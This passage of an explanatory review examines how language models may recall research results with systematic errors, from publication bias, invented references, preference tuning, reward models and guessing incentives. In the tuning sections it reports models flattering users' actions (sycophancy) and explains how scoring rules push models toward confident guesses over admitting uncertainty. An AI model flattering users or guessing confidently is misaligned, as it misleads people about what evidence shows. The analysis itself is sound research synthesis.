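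The main analysis ignores the direction of the errors, but Li and Ji report the direction of some errors by GPT-4o-mini. Within one experiment, the model overestimated how much messages changed attitudes and underestimated how much writing a letter from one's future self changed behaviour.

GPT-4o-mini also overstated the link between beliefs and actions. The correlation between believing in climate change and doing an environmental task was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among simulated ones. A model that recalled only that a message changed people's beliefs might also report that it changed their behaviour. Li and Ji did not test recall, and larger models may do better.

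Their criticism does not apply to Vivalt's study in the same way, because Vivalt asked for the effects directly and scored them against the reported effects. The result therefore does not depend on how realistic any simulated answers looked.

### Did errors on sensitive topics have a direction?

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) tested whether language models could predict 1,261 conclusions from 276 economic field experiments. For each conclusion, a model received the experiment's design and chose between the true finding, its reverse and a third statement, usually that there was no relationship. GPT-4o chose correctly 78% of the time when prompted to reason first.

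Most of the papers came out before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so the score may partly reflect memory. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was highest for papers from 2024, which they take as evidence against memorisation. But economists often circulate papers long before a journal publishes them, so GPT-4o's training data could have included some of those findings too.

When asked repeatedly, the models got about 71% of the conclusions right almost every time and about 18% wrong almost every time, so taking the most common answer would rarely correct a mistake.

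Chen and colleagues conclude that models struggle with ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Their regressions support a narrower claim, since none of these topics had a significant effect on accuracy on its own. In some tests, accuracy depended on the combination of a topic with the tone of the finding. Without the prompt to reason first, GPT-4o predicted findings about ethnicity more accurately when they were positive in tone. This could mean that it expected positive findings about ethnicity, but the analysis does not show whether its wrong answers reversed the negative findings or predicted no effect.

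For ethical dilemmas, the coefficient had the opposite sign. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to avoid negative conclusions. But if the coding is the same as for ethnicity, GPT-4o was more accurate on negative conclusions than on positive ones, and the results for the two topics do not show a common bias toward positive conclusions.

Both patterns lost statistical significance when GPT-4o reasoned before answering, and the topics and tones together explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy. The analysis covers only 955 of the 1,261 conclusions because a content filter prevented Claude from labelling the rest, so the most sensitive findings may be missing.

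*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* is also mainly about direction. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated foreign-policy decisions by groups and found that the treatment effects had the same sign as in human groups in five of six comparisons. They add that a simulation can be informative even when it gets the size of an effect wrong. A model that predicts a result it can't recall could therefore get the direction right and still give a badly inflated figure.

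### From forecast to fallback

Vivalt's results suggest that when a current model has forgotten the result of an economic experiment, the forecast it gives instead could be fairly close to the truth. If it partly remembers the result, the error should usually be smaller. For example, if the model gives equal weight to an accurate memory and a forecast that is off by 0.053, the recalled figure would be off by less than 0.03.

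Surprising studies are the exception, because shrinkage moves their recalled results toward the forecast even when forecasts are accurate on average. In a field where many promising programmes have failed, most of these errors would be upward.

A better prior can also make forgetting harder to notice. A model that forecasts well will often name roughly the right result without remembering the paper, so its recall score can improve while its memory stays the same. Its remaining errors will be concentrated in studies with unexpected results.

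Fallback answers in everyday use are probably less accurate than the forecasts Vivalt collected. The models had detailed plans to work from, and their forecasts tended to be better for studies with longer descriptions. Someone asking a chatbot about a study may give only its topic or an author's name. Vivalt also asked explicitly for an average that allowed for uncertainty. When a person just asks what a study found, a model might give a figure that sounds like a typical published finding. Forecasts of recent economic experiments also may not be a good guide to priors in medicine or psychology.

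Testers could check the link between forecasts and recall by pairing new studies with obscure older ones of the same kind. They would ask the model to forecast the new results and recall the old ones, using equally detailed descriptions that left out the findings. If the recalled results leaned in a direction that the forecasts did not, the model's prior alone could not explain it. The model's forecast ranges could also help define which results were surprising. In Vivalt's study, five of the six models gave 80% ranges that contained between 75% and 83% of results.

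## How training text could tilt recall

A model's forecasts and its recall both come from its training text, so an imbalance in that text could tilt either one. Four features of the text could do this: how often it repeats a result, how closely that result resembles others, which results were published, and how people retell them. Much of the evidence comes from testing whether models remember papers' titles and authors, which are easier to check than findings.

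### Results that the text rarely repeats

A neural network meets far more facts in training than it can store separately, so its memories overlap and interfere with one another. Smith and colleagues, who tested recall of scholarly references, treat recall as a matter of signal and noise. Repetition in the training text strengthens the signal for a fact, and a larger model has less interference. They fitted this formula to 16 models:

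quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable settings) in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A score of 1 means that the references are correct and relevant. The formula gives these scores for the topics with the fewest and the most works:

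| Parameters | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 405 billion | 0.35 | 0.81 |

A model has to be eight to nine times larger to reach the same score on a topic with a thousandth as many works. Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout.

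Fame also affects recall of individual papers. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

The smallest models filled gaps in their recall with common names and titles. Llama 3.2 1B produced nine references on political science, and eight were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B used the surname Smith in all 24 topics.

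Rarity in training text lowers w, the weight on memory in the shrinkage formula, so a rare result moves further toward the prior when recalled. Rarity alone doesn't determine whether that move is up or down. The upward and downward errors cancel if texts mention surprising failures as rarely as surprising successes, but not if successes get more coverage, as with the tutoring model that moved a weak result further toward its prior than a strong one. Wang and Chen's models were also more accurate on widely cited Cochrane reviews, more of which may have reached positive verdicts.

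Smith and colleagues did not control the training text, so they cannot show that repetition caused the better recall. The number of works on a topic is also only a rough guide to what was in a model's training text. Smith and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the formula holds for numerical facts, which would include effect sizes.

### Similar studies that merge

A model can misremember even a well-known result if it confuses it with another. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, without a search tool, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were entirely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper.

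One of the flawed references listed "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues. The first half is the title of their famous 2014 paper, and the second half sounds like a survey article. The authors and journal match a 2020 paper with almost the same title as the 2014 one. The model made this error even though the 2020 paper had 19,612 citations, probably because the 2014 paper was famous too.

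Niimi estimates that accuracy starts to rise steeply at about 90 citations and that recall becomes nearly word-perfect at 1,248. The second threshold is the citation count of the least-cited paper in a group that GPT-4.1 reproduced almost perfectly, but the model still made mistakes about more heavily cited papers, with 3,143 and 12,218 citations.

Numbers were the hardest details for the model to recall. Accuracy on titles and first authors rose steadily with citations, while accuracy on co-authors and journal names improved only above roughly 1,000 citations. Volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for very famous papers. Accuracy on the publication year barely correlated with citations (0.04), and Niimi suggests that the model guesses the year from when research on the topic was most active.

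In all four flawed references that Niimi compares with the originals, the model gave the year as 2023, which was too late by one, two, three and three years. But Niimi's prompt included a sample record dated 2023 and a request for recent papers, so copying from the prompt explains these four errors at least as well as anything in the training text.

A larger audit, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026), also found that most bad references are distorted versions of real ones. It checked 69,557 references from ten models against three databases. Of the references that failed, 89% still resembled a real paper fairly closely and only 6% resembled none. The failure rates, which ranged from 11% to 57% depending on the model, therefore include many real papers cited with a few wrong details. With looser matching, the rates fall to between 9% and 24%.

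Blending moves a recalled number toward a better-known related result, as Claude's mixtures of first and revised economic figures showed. If a famous study reported an effect of 0.60 and a less famous replication reported 0.10, a model asked about the replication might mix in 40% of the original and answer 0.30. When asked about the original, it might mix in only 10% of the replication and answer 0.55. The errors are +0.20 and −0.05, so the average error is upward, but only because the larger result is the more famous one. If the famous study had found 0.10 and the replication 0.60, the average error would be downward by the same amount.

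### Results that never reached print

Whether the famous result is usually the larger one depends partly on what gets published. Positive or significant results are more likely to be published, which is called publication bias. Many of the unpublished results never reach a journal. Sungmin Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a study of US government-funded experiments which found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results.

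Favouring significant results inflates published effects even when every paper is honest. Suppose a tutoring programme has a true effect of 0.20 and many teams test it with 50 pupils in each group. Chance typically shifts each team's result by about 0.20 in either direction, so a result has to reach about 0.39 to count as significant. Only one trial in six does, and those trials report an average effect of 0.50. If journals publish only those trials, readers see an effect two and a half times the real one.

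Bartoš, Maier and colleagues (2022), in *Footprint of Publication Selection Bias on Meta-Analyses*, estimated the inflation in more than 68,000 meta-analyses.

| Field | Published effect divided by corrected effect | Average inflation (Cohen's d) | Median probability of an effect, before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.62 | 0.13 | 38% | 30% |
| Environmental sciences | 1.78 | 0.33 | 99.8% | 71% |
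| Psychology | 1.39 | 0.13 | 98.9% | 56% |
| Economics | 2.16 | 0.15 | 99.9% | 30% |

Psychology has the lowest ratio partly because its effects are larger to begin with. The medical figures come from Cochrane reviews, which also cover outcomes such as side effects, where researchers may have little interest in finding a difference. Bartoš and colleagues corrected for the filter by looking for patterns it can produce, such as small studies that report unusually large effects, but these patterns can have other causes. The ratios also depend on the assumption that an effect exists, so they understate the exaggeration when there is no effect.

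The publication filter affects recall only through the prior, because accurately recalling an inflated figure is not a recall error. If real tutoring effects average 0.20 and published ones average 0.43, a model trained on publications will have a prior centered on 0.43. With a weight of 0.6 on memory and 0.4 on the prior, it will recall a published effect of zero as 0.17. If it had been trained on an unfiltered literature, it would recall the same effect as 0.08.

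Yet the filter does not make recall too positive on average across the published studies. A prior of 0.43 matches their average effect, so the model lowers the large effects by as much as it raises the small ones. Recall becomes too positive on average if the model recalls null results less well, or if the tester chooses studies from a less filtered source.

Registered Reports, which journals accept before anyone knows the results, are one such source. Lee cites a comparison in psychology in which 96% of 152 standard papers reported a positive result, against 44% of 71 Registered Reports. A model that recalled none of these results and answered "positive" 96% of the time would match the rate for the standard papers but overstate it by 52 percentage points for the Registered Reports. The two formats may also attract different hypotheses, so selection for positive results may not account for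 the whole difference.

Vivalt's forecasting test gives some reason to doubt that current models simply absorb the published averages. Bartoš and colleagues found the greatest relative inflation in economics, yet the best models' calibration slopes for economic experiments were much closer to 1 than a twofold exaggeration would produce. But the papers in that test had passed through some of the same publication filter, and experiments with registered plans are probably less affected by it than the economics studies Bartoš and colleagues examined.

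### A refuted finding that stays in print

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control runs down with use, so people who have just resisted one temptation do worse on the next task that requires restraint. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) uses ego depletion to show how a refuted finding can survive in the text that AI systems read. Many experiments and review articles followed the original claim, but in 2016 a large replication across many laboratories, with methods fixed in advance, found little support for it.

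The earlier papers remained in journals, textbooks and websites after the replication. If training text contains ten positive accounts of ego depletion for every negative one, a model that has forgotten a particular study's result will usually be right if it guesses that the study found the effect, but it will be wrong for nearly every failed replication it has forgotten. All three mechanisms make the model more likely to recall a failure as a success, because failures are rarer, closely resemble successes and conflict with the prior.

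The 2016 replication would be a poor test because it is famous enough for models to recall. Small failed replications that few people discussed would be better tests. Chauhan gives no count of papers for and against ego depletion and did not test a model on it. In the worked example, an AI system searches mainly the older papers and then proposes ego depletion as a promising idea, which is a failure of search as much as of memory.

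Chauhan also tries to estimate the size of the distortion. The paper assumes that about 92% of published hypotheses in psychology appear successful, while 36% of the findings in a large replication project held up. The difference of 56 percentage points is only a rough guide, because a failed replication does not prove that the original hypothesis was false. Chauhan argues that an automated research system could amplify the problem 2.18 times, but this figure comes from multiplying three assumed factors (1.4, 1.3 and 1.2), not from measuring any system.

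### How retelling keeps the headline and loses the number

A trial's exact result may appear in one table, while its abstract, press release and news coverage repeat a simpler version many times. Each retelling tends to omit details such as the margin of error, the comparison group or the fact that the benefit appeared only in a subgroup. In training text that includes all of these sources, "the programme works" will appear far more often than "d = 0.22".

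Niimi found that GPT-4.1 was best at recalling a paper's title and first author, which people repeat whenever they mention the paper. It was poor at recalling page numbers, which appear in little besides reference lists. By analogy, this suggests that a model would recall the gist of a trial more readily than its effect size, and then supply a number that fits the gist.

Retelling errors should differ from shrinkage when results fall close to the significance threshold. Suppose two tutoring trials report effects of 0.22 and 0.18, only the first is significant, and reporters write that tutoring worked in the first trial and failed in the second. A model that recalls only the headlines might give 0.40 and 0, with errors of +0.18 and −0.18. Shrinkage toward 0.40 would instead raise both answers. A tester could look for retelling errors in pairs of trials just above and below the threshold.

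Retelling makes results look better overall only if people retell successes more often than failures, or describe failures too kindly. There is some evidence for both. Chauhan cites research showing that negative findings are less likely than positive ones to appear in a paper's title, abstract or keywords. Several abstracts of the cancer trials that o1 misread had conclusions that left out the failed main outcome. The official claim about plasma therapy confused relative with absolute risk, and this single retelling made the benefit look roughly ten times larger.

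None of this shows that a model has learned the exaggerated version, since its training text may also include the criticism. Researchers could test the mechanism by comparing a model's errors on trials whose press releases exaggerated the result with its errors on similarly well-known trials whose press releases did not, and checking whether the errors match the exaggeration.

### What invented references reveal

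Reference audits can directly measure one kind of tilt, toward prominent papers and authors, because databases record how prominent each one is. In Naser's audit, the real papers that models recalled had median citation counts from about 360 to about 1,130, depending on the model, compared with medians between 50 and 100 for the fields.

Much of that gap has an ordinary explanation, because the prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" work, and human reference lists also favour highly cited papers. The share of papers that are free to read is better evidence about training text, because the prompts did not ask for free papers. Between 77% and 92% of the papers the models suggested were free to read, compared with 50% to 55% of the literature as a whole. Influential papers may be free to read more often than others, which could account for part of this difference.

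Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* by checking 111 million references in 2.5 million actual papers for titles that did not exist. Some references had always failed such checks because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so they counted only the increase after language models came into wide use. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained almost 147,000 invented references in 2025.

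On arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before publication, author names in invented references were 22% less likely than those in real ones to match an existing researcher. The researchers they did match had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those credited in comparable real references. Male names were also more common in the invented references, by 6.4 percentage points, a difference Zhao and colleagues call suggestive.

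This looks like a bias toward prominent people, although the matching could exaggerate it. An invented name is more likely to match that of a prolific author by chance, particularly since the researchers accepted a match only if the person had worked on a similar subject. The manuscripts' authors may also have deleted references with unfamiliar names and kept plausible ones. But the real references in the same manuscripts also cited more productive and more cited authors than the references in similar papers did, and mistaken matches to invented names can't explain that.

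Recalling prominent papers more often would tilt a model toward positive results only if those papers report larger or more favourable effects than others. The audits did not examine what the papers found. A researcher could check this by comparing the average effect in the real papers a model recalls on a question with the average across all studies in a thorough meta-analysis of the same question.

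Naser also found that 95.6% of the titles that at least three models independently produced matched a real paper, compared with only 16.5% of those that a single model produced. Agreement between models would be a much less reliable check for findings. There are so many plausible titles that two models rarely invent the same one, but a trial has only a few plausible outcomes, so two models could more easily give the same wrong one.

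### Do models expect trials to succeed?

If the published record has made models too optimistic, they should overestimate how often trials succeed. In April 2026, Lee proposed an experiment to test this but did not run it. Several models would estimate the chance of success for each of 200 to 500 completed trials from the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, with the outcomes hidden. Lee expects the models to systematically overestimate the chance of success for trials that failed.

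That result alone would not show optimism. Nobody can identify every failure in advance, so even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives many failed trials a fair chance of success. A forecaster is optimistic if its average predicted chance of success, over all the trials, exceeds the share that succeeded. *DeepImagine* (2026) reports that 50.45% of 14,451 recent phase 2 and phase 3 drug trials missed their main objectives, which suggests that share might be about half.

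An older study, *Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), comes close to the proposal. It had five language models classify trials as successes or failures. GPT-3.5 classified about 2,200 trials and correctly identified fewer than 1% of the failures, while Llama 3 identified 9%. The results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o rest on only about 40 trials each, and the paper gives the share of failures GPT-4o identified as 15% in one place and 21% in another. Classification also exaggerates optimism. A model that gave every trial a 55% chance of success would classify them all as successes, although its average forecast would be only slightly too high.

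In Fezzi's test, newer models erred in the opposite direction, but the test measured whether trials were completed, not whether the drugs worked. The study is more useful as a warning about how to run Lee's experiment. When a trial stops early, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who joined, which was typically 47% of the plan, so a prompt that includes this number reveals part of the answer. Models also remember many old trials. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked a random completed trial above a random stopped one 90% of the time on the main set, but only 72% of the time on trials that ended after GPT-5.5's training cutoff. Some of that drop may be because the later trials were harder to predict.

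Researchers could get part of the answer without querying any more models. Koyun has released three models' predictions for 878 comparisons between treatments, and the actual results. If someone marked which outcomes are good and which, like deaths, are bad, subtracting the actual results from the predictions would show whether the models overestimated the treatments' benefits. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 70B, 217 of the comparisons come from trials that finished after its training data ended, so it could not have recalled their results.

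New trials would be better still. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set up a forecasting contest that uses only trials with no public results before the deadline. Because results often leak early, they search for them in news stories, conference reports and company statements as well as the registry. One of their sets has 857 questions about 240 trials, most about whether a treatment will do significantly better than its comparison. A tester could ask models for probabilities on such questions and compare the average with the share of treatments that succeeded.

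Evidence from outside medicine is mixed. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked models for the chance that something would go well and, separately, for the chance that it would go badly. If a model gives 70% for passing an exam and 45% for failing it, the total is 15 points too high, which counts as optimism. Fourteen of 16 finished models scored as optimistic. But a model that overestimates whatever outcome the question names would also score as optimistic.

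Cho and Koshiyama also tested 11 base models, whose answers reflect the effect of training text more directly. Six leaned toward optimism and five toward pessimism. If human writing were generally optimistic, most of them should have leaned toward optimism. However, the scenarios concerned everyday life, business and health rather than research findings, and several of the base models often failed to give a usable answer. In Igoe and colleagues' test of biological hypotheses, two finished models gave probabilities that were too low.

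Even if models clearly overestimated trial success, that would not prove publication bias was the cause. Lee therefore suggests comparing medical specialties. If publication bias is the cause, models should overestimate success most in the specialties where the published record exaggerates it most.

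## How preference tuning could tilt recall

Preference tuning could also move recalled results toward what people expect, because raters who cannot check a figure may reward an answer that sounds familiar, confident or responsible. The most direct evidence comes from tests of two models before and after tuning, but the task measured judgement rather than recall.

### What a reward model learns

Preference tuning often starts with pairs of answers to the same question. A rater picks the better answer in each pair, and developers train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives every answer a score, or reward. Under the usual formula, only the difference between two scores matters:

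chance that raters prefer answer 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(reward 2 − reward 1))

Suppose a tutoring trial found no benefit. One answer reports this correctly, and another wrongly reports the gain most people would expect. If raters who can't look up the trial choose the wrong answer 60% of the time, the reward model has to score that answer higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, to match their choices.

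The developers then adjust the language model to earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the version they started with. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, set out the standard solution, in which β is the strength of the penalty:

tuned probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

If the starting model gave the correct answer 70% of the time and the expected but wrong answer 30% of the time, tuning with a β of 1 would multiply the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5, and the correct answer's share would fall to 61%. With a β of 0.1, tuning would multiply those odds by about 58, and the correct answer's share would fall to 4%. A mild preference among raters can become a near-certain mistake because tuning optimizes for higher reward instead of reproducing the raters' 60–40 split.

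Real training usually ends before reaching this solution. Raters also see very few of the studies that users later ask about, so the reward model would have to learn a general rule, such as favouring expected results. A little checking would remove the problem. If raters looked up the trial in one of every six comparisons, and always chose the correct answer when they did, the wrong answer's win rate would fall from 60% to 50% (0.6 × 5/6).

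### Do raters prefer what sounds familiar?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether raters favour typical text, meaning text to which a base model assigns high probability. They used 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings. When one answer was more typical by one standard deviation, the odds that raters judged it more helpful were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high, so they would choose it about 59% of the time. In four other preference datasets, one of them rated by GPT-4, raters preferred the more typical answer in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs, without any adjustment for correctness.

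The 59% does not show that raters prefer expected findings, although it is close to the 60% in the tutoring example. How typical a long answer is depends mostly on its wording and barely changes if "0.10" becomes "0.40". The correctness scores were also ratings, so a wrong answer that sounded right could have scored as well as a correct one.

Zhang and colleagues add this taste for typical text to the reward, with a weight α. For answers that are otherwise equally good, the solution becomes:

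tuned probability ∝ (starting probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

With a γ of 2, a model that gave the correct answer 70% of the time would give it 84% of the time after tuning. If it gave the correct answer 40% of the time and the expected answer 60%, its rate of correct answers would drop to 31%. A preference for typical text would therefore strengthen whatever tendency the training text had produced, improving recall of results the model usually gets right and worsening recall of those it usually gets wrong.

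It would also make the errors more consistent. If a base model answers 0.10 on four tries out of ten and 0.40 on the other six, the variation is at least a sign of doubt, which is lost if a tuned model answers 0.40 every time. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes earlier work in which preference optimisation reduced the variety of models' answers. After tuning, all the answers to a question had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions.

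*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that training on example answers can leave a model's output either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. There is also some evidence against a feedback loop in which tuned models act as raters and reward increasingly typical text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how it judges text.

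Prompting can recover some of the variety lost in tuning. When asked to name a US state, tuned models kept answering California or Texas. When Zhang and colleagues asked for several answers with a probability for each, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text. A tester could ask for a trial's possible effect sizes in the same way. If a model answers 0.40 when asked directly but gives the true figure of 0.10 a high probability, it still encodes the result, and tuning becomes a more likely cause of the error.

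### Why guessing can make errors one-sided

Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn this preference, according to the review *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Developers' tests create a similar pressure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A guess can only help on such a test, so developers who want high scores have a reason to produce models that guess.

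Their argument is about how many errors a model makes, but the scoring rule also affects the direction of those errors. Suppose a model has forgotten the results of 100 trials and knows only that 60% of similar trials succeed.

| Strategy | Correct | Failures recalled as successes | Successes recalled as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "succeeded" | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Guess in proportion, 60–40 | 52 | 24 | 24 |
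| Say "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Right-or-wrong scoring favours the first strategy, whose errors all make results seem more successful than they were. This bias appears even though nobody involved prefers good news.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and deducting more points for mistakes when that threshold is higher. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that guessed "succeeded" with 60% confidence would then lose 3 points per question on average, so its best response would be "I don't know".

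The wording of an answer gives users little warning that it is a guess. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no hedge, compared with 88.9% of their right answers. The study tested finished models, so it can't show whether tuning caused the unwarranted confidence.

### Two models before and after tuning

Lee and colleagues also ran their test on the base and tuned versions of two Qwen models, asking each to predict the direction of economic findings.

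| | Qwen 3-14B, base | Qwen 3-14B, tuned | Qwen 3-8B, base | Qwen 3-8B, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, uncontested findings | 53.7% | 69.3% | 55.7% | 71.6% |
| Accuracy, contested findings | 44.3% | 52.2% | 46.3% | 57.5% |
| Accuracy gap toward intervention | +11.5 | +16.4 | +9.9 | +20.3 |
| Directional error score | −2.0 | +9.6 | +1.9 | +16.9 |

Both base models were already more accurate on findings that suited supporters of government intervention, so tuning did not create that accuracy gap. But the base models' errors were split almost evenly between the two directions, and after tuning they leaned toward intervention. The larger model went from about 9 more errors toward the market side to about 33 more toward the intervention side. The smaller one went from about 8 more errors toward intervention to about 49 more.

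Tuning also made both models more accurate. Accuracy on market-side findings rose by about 7 points in each model, and accuracy on intervention-side findings rose by about 12 points in the larger model and 18 in the smaller one. These estimates assume that the base versions, like the tuned ones, were right about one in ten of the findings that matched neither camp. The tuned models would therefore answer questions about market-side findings more accurately than the base versions, despite their stronger lean.

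The published share of intervention-side results, 57.7%, explained much of the gap in the main test, but it explains less of the change after tuning. Under the same assumptions about guessing, the base models chose the intervention side in about 57% and 59% of the guesses that picked a side, close to the published share, while the tuned models chose it in about 64% and 67%.

That is the best available evidence that tuning can itself add a lean, but it covers only two models from one developer. Chance could account for much of the 4.9-point change in the larger model's gap. The tuned versions had also gone through every stage of post-training, including training to follow instructions, so preference tuning may not be the cause. Base models often handle formatted questions badly, and some of their errors may have been close to random. Tuning could then have reduced those errors and exposed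 an existing lean that they had partly hidden.

Other comparisons gave mixed results. Tuning led two small models to propose far fewer null hypotheses, but it did not have this effect on a third model. Based on differences between model families, Lee and colleagues suggest that each company's post-training may strengthen or weaken a model's lean.

### Reward models trained on facts

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models directly. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. Three publicly available reward models, all trained on ordinary preference data, gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

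The raters' politics could explain that result, so the researchers trained new reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They used four sets of facts, including science exam questions and claims based on Wikipedia, and base models of three sizes. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model still scored the left-leaning statements higher. The lean was usually stronger in larger models.

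The researchers removed explicit political content before training, so it was not the cause. It had made up about 2% of one set and less than 1% of the others. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning ones shared a style, such as frequent use of "not". Style could explain the result for the facts that language models had written for the study, but not for the other three sets, so the cause remains unknown.

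The left lean also varied by topic. It was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but on taxes the reward models preferred right-leaning statements. A general preference for the left would not produce that reversal. The models may have learned from pretraining which positions tend to appear alongside well-sourced facts, and those positions could differ by topic, though Fulay and colleagues did not test this.

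Later studies, summarised by Lee and colleagues, confirm that tuned models lean left but find that earlier questionnaires overstated the lean. They also find that small changes in a question's format can shift the result considerably. Lee and colleagues cite another study which found that larger models agree more with left-leaning parties.

All of this concerns opinions, and most of the paired statements don't involve a reported result that a model could recall wrongly. The experiment would matter for recall if the same reward models also gave higher scores to a wrong figure that favors the left than to a correct one that favors the right. Testers could check this without querying a chatbot by writing correct and incorrect summaries of real studies, with half the errors favoring each side, and comparing the rewards.

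### Does a prestigious source sway a model?

If tuning taught models to defer to institutions, they should be more likely to accept a claim when it comes with a citation to a prestigious source. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested this with 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each prompt attached a real or invented citation to a true or false claim, and the invented citations named journals and other outlets at four levels of prestige.

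Prestige made no consistent difference. Across the four prestige levels, each of the seven models' error rates varied by 0.5 to 3.7 percentage points, and none rose or fell steadily with prestige. An invented paper in a minor journal had about the same effect as an invented paper in *Nature*.

Adding a citation mattered more. Attaching an invented citation to a true claim raised every model's error rate, by between 3 and 22 points. The researchers describe this as deference to authority, but a model that deferred to the citations would have accepted more claims, both true and false. Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini instead made fewer errors on false claims with invented citations, as if the citations had made them more likely to reject a claim. The two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim. An AI judge labelled each response only as a hallucination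 or not, so some of the errors may have been about the invented source rather than the claim.

These models were judging a claim in front of them, so the test provides little evidence about whether they lean toward official positions when recalling a study. A famous journal also differs from a health authority. Khurana and colleagues cite a study by Schuster and colleagues that found models favor information backed by institutions when sources conflict, but that repetition by less credible sources can reverse this preference. Official positions could therefore tilt recall just because many web pages repeat them. To tell deference from repetition, a tester would need official positions that few pages repeat and popular claims that no official body supports.

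### The pull toward the person asking

The evidence that models favour the user is stronger. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. At that rate, if people approved of 40 actions out of 100, models would approve of about 60. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

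Approving of someone's conduct is very different from misreporting a trial. The study by Yun and colleagues is closer to misreporting, because its questions were about treatments and came with the trial abstracts. Some questions mentioned other people's views, such as "My doctor says X won't work for Y." The framing mattered most in questions about a treatment's effectiveness. Whether the language was technical or plain made no difference.

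The effect was small compared with the models' ordinary inconsistency, and the study measured only whether the answers agreed. Agreement could fall because a model went along with "How ineffective is X?" and became more negative, or because it objected to the question's assumption and became more positive. Counting how often each framing led to the answer that the treatment works would show which happened.

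Sycophancy could tilt recall in one direction if most users want the same answer. Suppose 70% of people who ask about a treatment hope it works and 30% doubt it, and the model shifts its recalled effect by 0.10 toward each user's view. The average error is then +0.04. Recall would likewise tilt toward an official position if most users accept it, and away from it if most are sceptical.

### Developers' rules and home countries

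Developers can also influence answers through the written rules they give raters. A rule to prefer answers that match official health advice would push all raters in the same direction. A rule to reward accurate reports of individual studies, including unwelcome findings, would counteract that. The first rule's effect on recall would depend on whether raters applied it only to requests for advice or also to questions about what a study found.

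If companies tuned their models to suit their governments, the models should favour their home countries. In 2025, *Do language models favor their home countries?* compared how GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral rated six world leaders on a five-point scale. The Chinese model, DeepSeek, rated Xi Jinping higher than the other three did, especially in simplified Chinese. But it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi. It also gave Taiwan and Japan its highest ratings among countries and international organisations. The French model, Mistral, did not rate Macron higher than the others did.

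Training text explains much of this better than national loyalty does. English was the most common language in DeepSeek's reported training documents, at 46%, and the Chinese-language answers were more favourable to Xi. DeepSeek also showed signs of following rules about what to omit. When it rated Xi, its written reasoning routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, and its final answers left them out. Such a rule may remove findings instead of changing them, and the remaining findings could then give a one-sided picture even if each is correct.

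The audit measured the models' opinions and tested whether these affected their factual judgements. When GPT or DeepSeek viewed a leader more favourably, it agreed more with flattering falsehoods about that leader. Agreement with unflattering falsehoods did not show the same clear pattern, and DeepSeek censored those about Xi and Macron. If recall works similarly, a model that views an institution favourably might be more likely to accept an exaggerated success than an exaggerated failure. The audit did not test this with scientific results.

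### When following the consensus is right

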